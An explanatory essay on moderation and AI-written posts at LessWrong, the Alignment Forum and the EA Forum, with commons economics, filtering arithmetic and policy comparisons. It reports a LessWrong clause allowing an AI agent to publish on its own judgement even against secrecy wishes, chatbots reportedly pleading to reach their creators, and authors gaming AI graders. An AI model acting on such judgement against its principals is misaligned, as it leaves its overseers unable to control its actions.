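# Keeping Alignment Research Discussion Rigorous as Newcomers and AI-Written Posts Multiply

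## Where alignment research is discussed and why volume threatens its quality

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with human intentions and values, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. In experimental work, researchers train a model, examine its internal workings and test how it behaves under pressure. Some work is mathematical, such as proofs about what an idealised agent would do. A large part is conceptual argument about systems that nobody has built yet. Experiments can inform such arguments but seldom settle them, so progress depends on people stating their arguments carefully enough for others to find the flaws. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of 2021 calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet share a framework for posing its problems or judging its answers.

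### The three forums

Much of the discussion of alignment research takes place on three public websites. LessWrong, founded in 2009, is a forum about reasoning and decision-making that became one of the main places to debate the risks of AI. A nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs it on donations, and in December 2025 told supporters that it needed about $2 million to get through the following year. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for established researchers that opened in 2018. The two sites share a database. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. In its first three years, the Alignment Forum gathered roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments from several hundred researchers, though only 50 to 100 people could post there without review.

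The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement that tries to work out, through evidence and argument, how to do the most good. AI risk is one of its many subjects. The forum opened in 2014 with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the forum's own entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a farewell post after about two years in charge of the site, Sarah Cheng (2026) puts the staff time spent on it in 2026 at a little over one and a half full-time jobs, down from about five before the 2025 cuts.

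The founders of the AI Alignment Forum deliberately chose a forum over a journal. When it opened, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that a website could deliver faster and more comprehensive peer review. Authors publish at once, many readers rate the work, anyone can link to it, and newcomers find the whole conversation in one place. Existing academic venues also suited the subject badly. In April 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal explained why the field needed a journal of its own. They complained that traditional journals are slow and often don't know the alignment literature, while machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability and rely on rushed reviewers. They also found feedback on the forums very uneven, with deep expert review rare for all but the most popular posts. Their journal began inviting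 papers only in September 2026, with general submissions planned for October, so for most of the field's history, any checking an argument received often took place in a comment section.

### What rigor requires of a forum

Rigor in such a discussion has four parts. Authors state claims clearly enough that a reader can tell what would make them false. They give reasons that readers can check, whether those are a proof, code or a chain of argument. Participants find errors. Authors also use earlier work, so that the discussion does not start over every month.

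The Alignment Journal's acceptance criteria add some detail. A conceptual argument should be "precise enough to be wrong". Caveats should appear as prominently as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. An empirical claim loses credibility to the extent that others struggle to reproduce it. The editors also ask for refutations and failed attempts, which fits the third requirement, since a field that publishes only successes has little way of learning where it went wrong.

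People can use earlier work without agreeing with it. A critic who knows the standard replies and still rejects one of the field's basic assumptions helps the field. But when someone proposes simply unplugging a dangerous machine, unaware that people have argued over that idea for years, readers have to repeat the same arguments.

A careful author can write clearly and give reasons that others can check without any help, but finding the errors usually takes another person who knows the subject and has an hour free. Rigor therefore depends as much on the forum, and how its readers spend their time, as on the post itself.

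### Text and attention as shared resources

The economics of shared resources explains why that time runs short. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, sort goods by how hard it is to keep people out and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A doughnut is a private good because it is easy to withhold and gone once eaten. Useful knowledge is a public good because it is hard to withhold and using it doesn't deplete it. An irrigation system is hard to keep people out of, but the water one farmer takes is lost to the others, which makes it what economists call a common-pool resource.

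The three forums are a research commons, a body of shared knowledge and discussion that many people use and maintain together. Ten thousand people can read a post without using it up, but the forums also depend on a common-pool resource that is limited, the attention of readers and moderators. An expert who spends forty minutes on a muddled post has forty fewer for the next one, and on an open site anyone can claim that time by posting. As an indication of what this attention is worth, the Alignment Journal expects to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review and about $3,000 in all for each paper, while forum authors draw on the same kind of labour for free.

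In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin gave the familiar argument that shared resources of this kind end in ruin. Herders each add cattle to a common pasture, because each keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage, until the grass is gone. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, object that Hardin treated every shared pasture as open to all. The standard models that followed also assumed that users never talk to one another and cannot change the rules. Real groups often talk and change their rules, and some have kept fisheries and forests going for generations. An unmoderated forum is fairly close to Hardin's pasture. Moderation is an imperfect way out, because writing and enforcing rules benefits everybody, but each member would prefer to leave that work to somebody else. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, similarly call peer review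 a public good that individual reviewers have little incentive to supply.

Ostrom, a political scientist, compared many such groups and in 1990 published eight design principles, features that she found in most of the lasting arrangements and missed in the failed ones:

- The boundaries of the commons are clear.
- The rules fit local needs and conditions.
- The people whom the rules affect can usually take part in changing them.
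- Outside authorities respect the members' right to make their own rules.
- The community has a system for monitoring its members' behaviour.
- Penalties are graduated, starting light and growing heavier.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and at low cost.
- Governance works in nested layers, with small units inside larger ones.

Hess and Ostrom warn against treating the list of principles as a recipe. The principles come from small groups of similar people, and no particular set of rules was reliably associated with success. They considered it an open question whether the principles apply to something as large as a knowledge commons, and researchers have since studied that question on Wikipedia. An online forum also differs from a fishery because its operators don't know how many people or programs will submit something tomorrow, while people in a fishing village know roughly how many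 boats it has.

### Effort as a signal

Readers have never been able to examine everything, so they have long used cues such as visible effort to decide what deserves their attention. A commenter in an EA Forum thread, *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, explains that a post used to take much longer to write than to read, so its existence showed that somebody had thought the subject worth several hours, and engaging with it was a sensible default. With large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text, a long post may now take its author a minute to produce and each reader ten minutes to read.

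In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that observers can infer quality from an act that takes effort if it takes able people less effort than others, since then only the able find it worthwhile. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested whether writing had worked this way on Freelancer.com, where coders apply for small jobs with a short written proposal and a price. The study used an LLM to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before LLMs came into wide use, raising the score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Better-fitted proposals reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the coder would finish the job, so employers had good reason to care about fit. After LLMs came into wide use, fit improved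 an applicant's chances much less. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, a better fit was associated with less effort and no longer predicted a finished job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market with no written signal at all. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model was estimated on data from before LLMs and assumes that the signal vanishes completely, so these percentages describe an extreme case. A worker's visible record, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that the proposals had revealed, so employers had little else to judge by. Employers as a group still came out about even, because the weaker workers they now hired were also cheaper. Forum readers have no similar compensation, because a bad post takes as long to read as a good one, and often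 longer.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 to three preprint servers, where researchers share work before peer review. Authors who began using LLMs went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on the Social Science Research Network than similar authors who did not. More complex prose went with a higher chance of later publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance for LLM-assisted papers. Referees' scores for the 7,243 submissions to a large machine learning conference in 2024 showed the same reversal.

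The evidence is correlational. Kusumegi and colleagues inferred LLM use from the wording of abstracts, which misses authors who edit the output heavily, and people who use LLMs may differ from those who do not. The models of the time were also far weaker than today's, and the researchers expect later ones to have larger effects. Even so, the direction of the result is a problem for forums, because polished writing used to be a weak sign of merit and may now count against a post.

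The old signal was unfair because it reflected command of English and spare time as well as thought. In the same data, the largest gains in output, from 43% to 89% depending on the server, went to researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom had presumably found it very hard to write in a second language. In the EA Forum thread, which contains a similar objection, one member who works more than 60 hours a week says the choice is often between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it at all. The head of the team that runs the forum cites two authors who dictated detailed thoughts to an LLM and got a good post out of it. Both are fair points about particular authors, but they do not help a reader who faces a list of unfamiliar names and cannot tell which long post had an hour of thought behind it.

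That reader's position is getting worse. LessWrong reports a rising number of submissions that look machine-written. The person who started the EA Forum thread describes opening the site to 15 or 20 new posts a day, most with long, vague titles and many from brand-new accounts. This member wanted to give newcomers a chance but found that the generated posts were drowning them out. Another participant replied that the voting system would cope, because posts that are hard to assess will get few votes and sink. That is partly right, but somebody has to read a post before voting on it, so voting uses up the reader attention it is meant to protect. If readers have stopped opening posts by strangers, a genuine newcomer's post will sink too.

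### Moderation as a classification problem

When the effort of making a submission no longer separates good ones from bad, somebody has to judge them. In April 2023, as public interest in AI brought a wave of new users to LessWrong, its moderators described this job as binary classification, which here means accepting or rejecting each item. A moderator can err by accepting a poor submission (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a worthwhile one (a false rejection). At any given level of discernment, a moderator can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other, because lowering the bar admits more good work and more bad.

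Where to set the bar is partly a matter of taste. The Alignment Forum, for example, openly accepts that it will miss some good work in order to keep a page that researchers can trust. The LessWrong moderators added that the right bar depends on how many newcomers arrive. A site with few newcomers can be lenient, but one with ten times as many might have to accept many mistaken rejections, because it could not absorb the bad posts that a lenient rule would admit.

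Some arithmetic shows why. What matters is the base rate, the share of submissions that are worthwhile before any screening. Let G be the number of good submissions and B the number of bad ones, and let the filter pass a fraction a of the good and a fraction f of the bad. The share of accepted posts that are good is then

aG / (aG + fB).

Suppose moderators receive 100 submissions, of which 20 are good, and they accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. They accept 18 good posts and 8 bad ones, so 69% of the posts on the site are worth reading. If 500 submissions arrive and still only 20 are good, equally skilled moderators accept 18 good posts and 48 bad ones, and the good share drops to 27%. A reader with time for 26 posts then finds about 7 good ones instead of 18.

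To get back to 69% without losing any more good work, the moderators would have to cut false acceptances from 10% of bad submissions to about 1.7%, or 8 out of 480. A stricter cut-off alone can't achieve this, because it also rejects more good submissions. For example, assume that moderators score every submission, that the scores of good and bad work form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that moderators can change only the cut-off. Returning to 69% would then mean passing only about 61% of the good submissions and 1.1% of the bad. The site would carry about 12 good posts and 5 bad ones, and the number of good submissions turned away would rise from 2 to nearly 8 out of 20.

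| Submissions | Good among them | Filter passes (good / bad) | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good share of accepted | Good turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 90% / 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% | 2 |
| 500 | 20 | 90% / 10% | 18 | 48 | 27% | 2 |
| 500 | 20 | 90% / 1.7% | 18 | 8 | 69% | 2 |
| 500 | 20 | 61% / 1.1% | about 12 | about 5 | 69% | about 8 |
| 500 | 100 | 90% / 10% | 90 | 40 | 69% | 10 |

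In the last row, the new arrivals are as good on average as the old ones, so 100 of the 500 submissions are worthwhile and the same filter still yields 69%. Growth lowers the quality of what a site publishes only when it lowers the base rate. Machine-written text is likely to do that, because it adds submissions much faster than it adds people with something to say. A burst of press coverage may do it too, if it brings in readers who don't yet know the basic arguments.

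False rejections are also harder to notice than false acceptances. Readers complain about bad posts that get through, but an author who is wrongly rejected may leave without the moderators ever learning what the site lost. These losses may fall more heavily on outsiders, because their work is often unfamiliar, and unfamiliar work is hardest for a hurried moderator to score.

Even if the share of good submissions stays the same, higher volume does harm by leaving moderators less time for each one. At ten minutes each, 100 submissions take about 17 hours to assess and 500 take 83. A team with only 17 hours would have about two minutes for each of the 500, and its judgement would probably suffer. Suppose 20 of the 500 are good, and the hurried team accepts 80% of the good submissions and 20% of the bad. The site would then publish 112 posts, of which 16 are worth reading.

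## How LessWrong decides which newcomers may post

LessWrong's moderators read a newcomer's first post or comment before other users can see it. Until spring 2023, they approved most of these submissions, even ones they thought were poor, and left readers to vote them down. By then the site's traffic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was in the news, and the moderators decided to reject more submissions themselves. Chatbots have since changed what newcomers submit, and the moderators have become stricter again.

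### The path of a first post

Before new users submit anything, the moderators send them a guide to the site's standards. In a note for first-time authors, LessWrong compares the first post to a university application. It asks for an opening that makes the main point obvious and advises against fiction and poetry until the author has had some plainer posts upvoted. LessWrong also forbids first-time writers to use any AI-written text.

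LessWrong first screens posts with software. In their March 2026 announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators explain that a detector estimates whether an AI wrote a post, and the site automatically rejects any post that scores above a set threshold. They had applied this rule mainly to new users, but they then extended it to established users and lowered the threshold.

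A moderator then reads what is left, often quickly. Before the 2026 changes, one moderator told a critic that about a dozen plainly machine-written posts arrived each day and that the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or roughly a minute each. Less obvious cases take longer, so the moderators want authors to get to the point. A comment under the April 2023 announcement, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, asks authors to say in about three sentences who the post is for and what it argues. Long manifestos and fiction are more likely to be rejected, partly because a busy reader can't judge them from the first few paragraphs.

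Posts about AI face a stricter standard simply because so many people submit them. One moderator advised anyone whose AI post fell short to read for about 16 hours, spend another four working on one open question, and then write again. The moderator was content to lose people with confused views who would not do those 20 hours of work.

A moderator rejects a post by ticking one or more standard reasons, and the author receives a longer explanation of each. The 2023 list included ignoring earlier discussion, muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction and introductory material about AI. Moderators can add a personal message. In one notice, LessWrong gave two reasons, insufficient quality for AI content and "Not obviously not Language Model", and suggested that the author try again with a short post built on the strongest argument. An author who did write the post unaided may message the team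 and try to convince them, but the team may still decline to publish it.

The rejected post then goes on a public page, usually with the reason attached. If the moderators approve the post, they can still slow its author down later with a rate limit, which caps how many posts or comments a user may make in a given period. They introduced these limits some months before April 2023, because even a temporary ban felt so drastic that they rarely imposed one. In an informal poll, many users preferred a rate limit to having their posts made less visible. But the moderators worried that a limit could amount to 80% of a ban without feeling like one to the person imposing it. They also wondered whether ten comments a week would be kinder than one a day, since a user could spend all ten on a single conversation.

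### Why the moderators stopped relying on downvotes

In *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), a moderator who posts as Ruby sketched a quality scale to help decide what standard to set.

| Level | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 7 | Work by the very top researchers |
| 6 | Work by aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people |
| 5 | Seems new and interesting |
| 4 | Goes beyond introductory questions |
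| 3 | Does not seem very wrong or confused |
| 2 | Written well enough, or at least earnest |
| 1 | Written by a human |
| 0 | Spam |

Until then the moderators had approved nearly everything at level 2 or above. If they thought a post was weak, they often approved it and immediately downvoted it. Ruby now expected to set the minimum somewhere between 2.5 and 4, and to raise it if many more newcomers came.

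Besides using up readers' time, "approve and downvote" left bad posts on the site. The site hid posts with very low scores from the front page, but they could still turn up in search results, on topic pages and in the list of recent discussions. The team could have hidden them in those places too, but it made little sense to publish posts and then work hard to stop people from seeing them. Ruby still planned to use the practice for posts that a moderator disliked but was not confident were bad.

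Rejection also has drawbacks. A few fallible people decide what everyone else may read, and a newcomer's comment may appear only after the conversation has ended. Ruby argued in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the announcement of the public list, that newcomers should find the new system less frightening because they would get quick feedback from one moderator instead of downvotes from many strangers. At least one newcomer agreed, having found early downvotes jarring, and much preferred a clear rejection to "a death by a thousand cuts". Ruby asked other recent arrivals for their views, but nobody has surveyed them.

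Ruby's 2023 scale is outdated in placing "written by humans" just one step above spam. A chatbot can now produce an essay that looks like level 3 or better at a glance, so a post may meet the standards for the higher levels without having been written by a human.

### How the submissions changed

The newcomers of 2023 were mostly people who had just heard about AI risk and raised questions that the standard introductions answer. By July 2025, one moderator was reporting 10 to 20 new users a day who presented themselves as case studies and said they had discovered an "emergent" or "recursive" process in conversation with a chatbot. Their writing usually looked AI-generated, and their evidence was usually a transcript in which they had, perhaps without realising it, prompted the chatbot to act like an AI that had woken up. The moderator asked for an article that might talk such people out of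 the belief, and another writer soon wrote one.

A colleague's table gave a lower figure, about 8 a day over the previous month, up from an average that had once been below one. The table left out rejected comments, and adding that month's 80 brings the total to nearly 11 a day, just inside the moderator's range. The moderator was also going by the morning queue, which usually held about 30 new users and often 60, because the team tended to put off the tedious job of reviewing them. Most of that queue was rejected as machine-written, but the moderator admitted to perhaps lumping several kinds of user together. The table is probably the better guide to this group. Eight months later the moderator remembered the estimate as 15 to 20, which is another reason not to rely on it.

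One user suspected that chatbots were sending these newcomers to LessWrong, and spent 20 minutes asking several where to publish this kind of material. Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and a free chatbot on another site all suggested LessWrong, and ChatGPT also listed the Alignment Forum. The test was small, and the user had mentioned LessWrong to two of the chatbots before, though most of the others ran without a login. The result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show how many newcomers arrived this way. Because LessWrong may receive far more than its share of these newcomers, its queue is not a reliable basis for estimating how common such beliefs are in the general population.

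By early 2026, fewer of these accounts were arriving, and posts that looked like research had partly replaced them. A typical author had spent months with ChatGPT on experiments in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They might have tried ablation, switching off part of the model to see what changes. They often said that they had trained in another field and had tried in good faith to check the work. The posts sounded plausible, but the writers seldom explained why the experiment should reveal anything interesting, and moderators disagreed about whether a few of the posts were genuine.

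A reader asked whether the technical work was real or invented. The moderator guessed that the writers had often built and run working code, but had then judged the result by asking the altered model simple questions whose answers meant little. Checking for that takes much longer than spotting a story about an awakened chatbot, because somebody has to understand the method. The moderator believed that most of these people had finished their project, asked a chatbot where to post it, and did not much want to start again.

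Later in 2026 a smaller group of newcomers appeared. Twice in one week, new users explained that Claude, Anthropic's model, had told them it badly needed to talk to its creators and wanted help posting about it. They usually brought a philosophical treatise that they attributed to the model. The moderator suspected that the model was Claude Opus 4.7 and still regarded the behaviour as role-play, but thought it plausible that some future model really would try to reach its developers. One possible test is whether the model raises the subject unprompted. A plea for contact means little at the end of a long conversation about AI and existence, but would deserve attention if it appeared in response to a request to build a web page.

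These users were also harder to turn away kindly. Many of the 2025 group seemed thrilled by their discovery, whereas the new ones believed they were living in a science-fiction story and were trying to do the right thing. Someone suggested sending them to a separate website, where researchers could study the messages together. The moderator feared the users would reinforce one another's misunderstanding there.

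### Telling a student from a machine

All this makes it particularly hard to decide whether to accept rough work from students. LessWrong has long served partly as a training ground, and its moderators have accepted work from students that they might not have accepted from a professional. A student who misreads an experiment can learn from a comment and may eventually correct others. As one commenter pointed out in early 2026, machine-written posts may soon match or beat student work on any simple test of quality. If the moderators keep a standard that students can meet, they will then also let in a great deal of machine-written text that doesn't benefit from feedback and makes the students' posts hard to find.

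A single good result would not settle the matter either. A moderator at Lightcone Infrastructure argues that it isn't enough for a piece to be true, because LLMs let large numbers of people submit claims they have not really checked. Readers need some assurance that the source is reliably right. A student can eventually provide that assurance through a record, but not through a first post.

People also don't divide neatly into students and machines. Another commenter imagined two self-taught newcomers. One writes code that correctly finds simple concepts inside a model, three years after academics did, and needs only a summary of recent work to become useful. The other pastes a list of numbers from a model into ChatGPT and asks how it feels about them, and probably needs several computer science courses. With a chatbot's help, both could submit equally polished reports. A third commenter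 asked why the site would welcome a heavily AI-assisted post from a junior researcher at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, but not a similar one from an outsider. Affiliation helps predict who will learn, but relying on it would shut out the people who most need an open forum.

The first of these commenters proposed two changes together. Anyone could post, but a post would become visible only if moderators thought it excellent, and that standard would rise as machine writing improved. Students would have a separate channel with a lower standard. The proposal depends on this channel because students do not improve with each new model release, so a rising standard alone would protect readers but make it harder for students to have their posts seen.

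LessWrong's experience with separate sections isn't encouraging. The old site had sections called Main and Discussion, and Ruby believed that people had fallen into bad habits in how they used the two. A more permissive section also needs its own filter, or it fills with work so poor that nobody reads it. In 2023 one moderator considered sending weaker newcomers to Shortform, the site's space for brief, rough notes, but Ruby opposed this. A user pointed out that notes there have no titles and attract few votes, so readers would struggle to find the good ones and the whole section could get worse.

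A learners' channel would also have to find teachers, because beginners benefit only if someone knowledgeable replies. One reader of the rejected posts warned that too many introductory questions would go unanswered, or get answers only from other enthusiastic beginners. People with machine-written studies would apply to the channel too, so the moderators would still have to decide who may post.

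Another commenter suggested letting an AI grade posts, arguing that readers care about quality, not about whether a machine wrote the text. The commenter included a version of the same argument written by Claude. A moderator found it much emptier than the original, and another reader had trouble paying attention to it. After rereading it carefully, the commenter agreed, having not examined it as closely as writing it by hand would have required. The commenter now thought that heavy AI involvement was a reasonable sign of low quality, at least for now.

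That episode is a stronger reason to distrust quick impressions of machine prose than to distrust AI grading, which nobody there tested. The moderator objected that the site lacks a measure of sound reasoning, so asking for one restates the problem. The July 2025 article for people who believe they have awakened a chatbot argued that a chatbot will praise or harshly criticize work on request but isn't sensitive to how good the ideas are. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an AI grader may now be worth trying. But authors could revise a post with the grading model until it earned a high mark, and the mark would then show little about how well they understood their work.

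A more modest proposal was for experienced researchers to publish open questions for people at different levels, with examples of useful results. The moderator agreed that the site should do more for these newcomers, but thought the first step was to tell them that their first round of work was "basically fake" and how to start over. Few people would take that well, but their responses would help the moderators, because how an author responds to criticism identifies a learner better than the first draft does. That is a reason to admit borderline authors under a tight rate limit and see what they post next, although this would be far too slow for a dozen posts a day.

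### What rejected authors can learn

The moderators address the worry that they might abuse their power mainly by publishing a list of the work they reject. Anyone can search it for good posts rejected by mistake, or check whether the moderators reject people for disagreeing with them. A user who objects can message the team, raise the case in the monthly open thread or write a post about moderation policy. When the list opened in 2023, one reader said that it hurt their eyes and made them respect the moderators more.

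LessWrong's *Moderation Log* tells rejected writers little about what to fix. In mid-2025 it opened with ten rejected posts, each with a short label. Eight of the labels concerned suspected AI writing. The other two read "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags", which gives a writer almost nothing to work on. Most of the rejected comments had no visible reason. People whose posts are rejected also receive a longer standard explanation, but it describes a type of fault without identifying the sentence or inference that failed. After moderators rejected one user's post as dependent on an LLM, the user insisted they had not used one and asked whether the ideas or the style had raised suspicion.

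The moderators have said openly why they don't explain rejections in more detail. In an April 2023 draft reply to rejected authors, they said they read most messages but didn't promise to answer, and they ruled out long exchanges. Spending ten minutes on feedback for each of eight rejected posts a day would take 80 minutes, and much of that time would go to people who had no plans to revise. Explaining exactly what made a post look machine-written would also help others disguise theirs.

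Publishing the list also embarrasses people, and Ruby admitted having no good solution. One commenter suggested leaving names off, which would let readers audit the decisions just as well. The newcomer who preferred a clear rejection asked people not to downvote and criticise rejected work, and suggested marking posts that might succeed after revision. A moderator could add the mark with one click, and promising authors would learn that their post may be worth revising, which they can't learn from the present labels.

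The list can discourage good newcomers too. In March 2026 a new member read it to learn what was unacceptable, and was surprised at how many posts had been rejected on suspicion of AI use. In *A letter to the Editor*, this member supported the rule in principle but feared it would catch people who naturally write in an orderly, formal way, and asked for "quality control, not a purity test". Another user replied that the policy was really about quality and that skilful use of AI would cause no trouble, but a newcomer who sees only the labels is unlikely to know that.

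### The missing error rate

Nobody has measured how often LessWrong rejects a good post, but the log contains at least one suspicious case. Among the rejected comments in mid-2025 was one from someone who described having taught a course on AI safety at Princeton, linked to the materials and offered to share the slides. No reason appeared beside the comment, though the moderators may have had a good one or may have reversed the decision later.

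In early 2026 a critic tried to count the rejections over AI writing by searching the log, and found about 12 that moderators had made by hand in six months. Software had made the vast majority. Since the site had accepted 507 posts in February alone, manual rejections of this kind were fewer than 1% of posts. The critic argued that the site had room to admit many more AI-written posts to find out whether any were valuable. A moderator told the critic to read the rejected posts and then say whether admitting them would improve the site. Anyone who samples those posts will probably agree with the moderator about most of them, but a reader skimming a page of bad posts is also likely to miss the rare good one that concerned the critic, for the same reasons that a moderator would.

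Even a small share of mistaken rejections could matter. At the July 2025 rate of eight rejections a day, the moderators would turn away about 240 posts a month. If 2% of those were worthwhile, the site would lose about five good posts a month, and at 10% it would lose 24. To find the real share, researchers could take a random sample of rejected posts, mix in some that the moderators accepted, remove the names and verdicts, and rate them all carefully. The public list makes such a study fairly easy to set up. To calculate the false rejection rate, they would also need to know how many good first posts the moderators accepted over the same period.

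Even that study would miss people who read the warnings and decided not to submit, because the log doesn't record them. LessWrong hasn't published figures on how many rejected authors try again or how many of those succeed, so it is unclear whether the advice in the notices helps any of them become useful contributors.

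## Rules on AI-written text at LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong and the EA Forum share many readers and receive much the same machine-written text, but they treat it differently. Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to mark AI-written passages in their posts, and its software rejects posts that seem to contain unmarked ones. The EA Forum publishes such posts and, since July 2026, has used software to label them. Both sites began with rules that relied more on authors' judgement, which lasted a year at LessWrong and two months at the EA Forum.

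### LessWrong's two rules

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the writer Gwern had proposed that people improve AI text before posting it to LessWrong, unless the point is to show what an AI wrote. In March 2025, LessWrong adopted a similar rule for established users. They could use AI as a writing or research assistant, but they had to add significant value and vouch for everything in the result. As a rough guide, the moderators asked for at least one minute of work per 50 words, enough to read the text several times and edit it properly. Authors also had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

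These standards did not apply to two kinds of AI text. Authors could include a labelled transcript in a collapsible section if the post made sense without it, and they could quote a model when its output was the subject of the discussion. A separate clause, still in force, covers AI agents, which are programs that can act on their own. An agent normally needs a human collaborator who vouches for the post. It may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and has concluded, after careful thought, that publishing it will make a good future for humanity substantially more likely, even if somebody wants the information kept secret.

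The requirement about style caused the most trouble. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators admit that it made the policy a ban in practice, and that they enforced the ban mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. As one commenter had pointed out in 2025, authors could also more or less meet the requirement by telling the model not to write like an LLM. Those who were caught had often not thought to hide their use of one.

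The March 2026 rule drops the style test and the minute count, and defines "LLM output" instead. Text counts as LLM output in any of three cases:

- An LLM wrote all of it.
- A person wrote it, and an LLM then substantially edited or revised it.
- An LLM wrote it, and a person then edited or revised it.

The exemptions cover code, human writing that an LLM has only lightly edited, and human writing that includes facts, examples or arguments the author found with an LLM's help. The last exemption does not apply if the author borrows the LLM's language. When asked what that meant, a moderator explained that whole phrases count, such as the headings chatbots often use, but single terms and useful concepts do not. The moderators define "substantially" only in a footnote, where they write that they will know it when they see it. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, later put the line somewhere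 between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs.

Authors must put LLM output in an LLM content block, whose heading names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. The detector ignores text in content blocks, but it can now reject an established user's post for AI text outside them, as it would a newcomer's. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, sampled 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users for 2026. The detector flagged 74% of those by new users and 6% of those by established users, up from 16% and 3% in 2024. Since 6% is about five posts, the wider rule probably affects few established users. One moderator called the new policy almost strictly more permissive than the old one, because established users may now publish AI text openly. A newcomer's post that consists mostly of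 content blocks is still unlikely to be approved.

Many readers had trouble seeing the blocks. The announcement contained one, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and set in a slightly different font, and one reader nearly complained that the moderators had broken their own rule before noticing it. Someone using a feed reader saw no marking at all. The designer wanted the blocks to be subtle because authors would avoid conspicuous ones. Any label that depends on authors' honesty has this problem, because fewer authors will use it if it puts readers off.

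The blocks are also designed for text in which human and AI passages are separate. One commenter objected that good collaborative writing almost never divides that way, and a moderator agreed that the blocks suit such work poorly. The advice for mixed text is to put it in a block labeled as the joint work of an LLM and a person.

### Disclosure and labels at the EA Forum

The EA Forum's moderators wanted something between a ban and complete reliance on votes. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, reasoned that a ban would take away a tool some writers find very helpful, while having no rule would let readers waste time on posts that look well made but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. The first version of the policy, on 7 May 2026, required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Fairless (2026), in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use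 disclosure*, had called for such a norm in February, on the forum and in organisations that publish research.

Readers soon complained about the notices. One said the default warning was scaring people into disclosing every use of an LLM, so posts opened with a sentence about copy-editing. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought a notice at the top implied that something was wrong with the post, and that some authors might choose less effective ways of working to avoid the notice. Tremlett confirmed that part of the aim was to discourage AI drafting slightly, and expected that this would rarely make a post worse.

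By July, the moderators had seen some authors add needless disclosure notices when they had used no AI or had used it only for research. Others opened low-effort generated posts by claiming to have substantially edited the text and to endorse it. Disclosure was therefore least useful for identifying these low-effort posts, which readers most needed to know about.

The revised EA Forum (2026) policy no longer requires authors to disclose AI writing in posts. Instead, software scans each post and assigns it to one of four bands: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text will get no label. Authors can check the label while drafting and dispute it later. The site doesn't label comments or short "quick takes", though the moderators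 would like people to disclose AI writing there. The moderators also move weak or off-topic posts from the front page to a "personal blog" category, and they consider fully AI-written posts overwhelmingly likely to be weak or off-topic.

| | LessWrong since March 2026 | EA Forum since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who marks AI text | The author | Software |
| What the mark covers | A passage | The whole post |
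| What happens to unmarked AI text | Software rejects the post if it scores too high | Software labels the post, which stays up |
| AI help with research | Needs no mark | Needs no mark |
| Effect of a mistaken high score | A good post does not appear | A good post loses readers |

The last row shows the main argument for labels. A wrongly labeled post stays published while its author contests the label in public, but the author of a wrongly rejected post has to persuade a moderator before it can appear. In the same month, the newsletter platform Substack gave readers a tool that scans text with the same detector. *Against Claudefishing* (Best, 2026) explained that the problem was readers giving their attention to something they wrongly believed a person had thought about, rather than AI use or poor quality.

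### The argument from testimony

To explain why it matters whether a person is behind the words, LessWrong's moderators drew on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by a user called TsviBT. Testimony here means a statement that a person offers as their own belief and is prepared to defend. The argument has four steps:

1. Readers care about the thinking that produced a text, and often care about it more than the words.
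2. Text from the LLMs of 2025 has no such thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore cannot play the part in communication that human text plays.
4. People should not share it as though somebody wrote it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT argues that writers' reasons matter even when two people publish identical texts, because readers do more than take in sentences. Most claims are hard to check, so people remember who has been right before and on which subjects. They also ask follow-up questions and trace claims back to their source. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of dishonesty, but each heard it from Eve, there is only one witness. Readers can't do any of this properly if nobody held the belief being stated.

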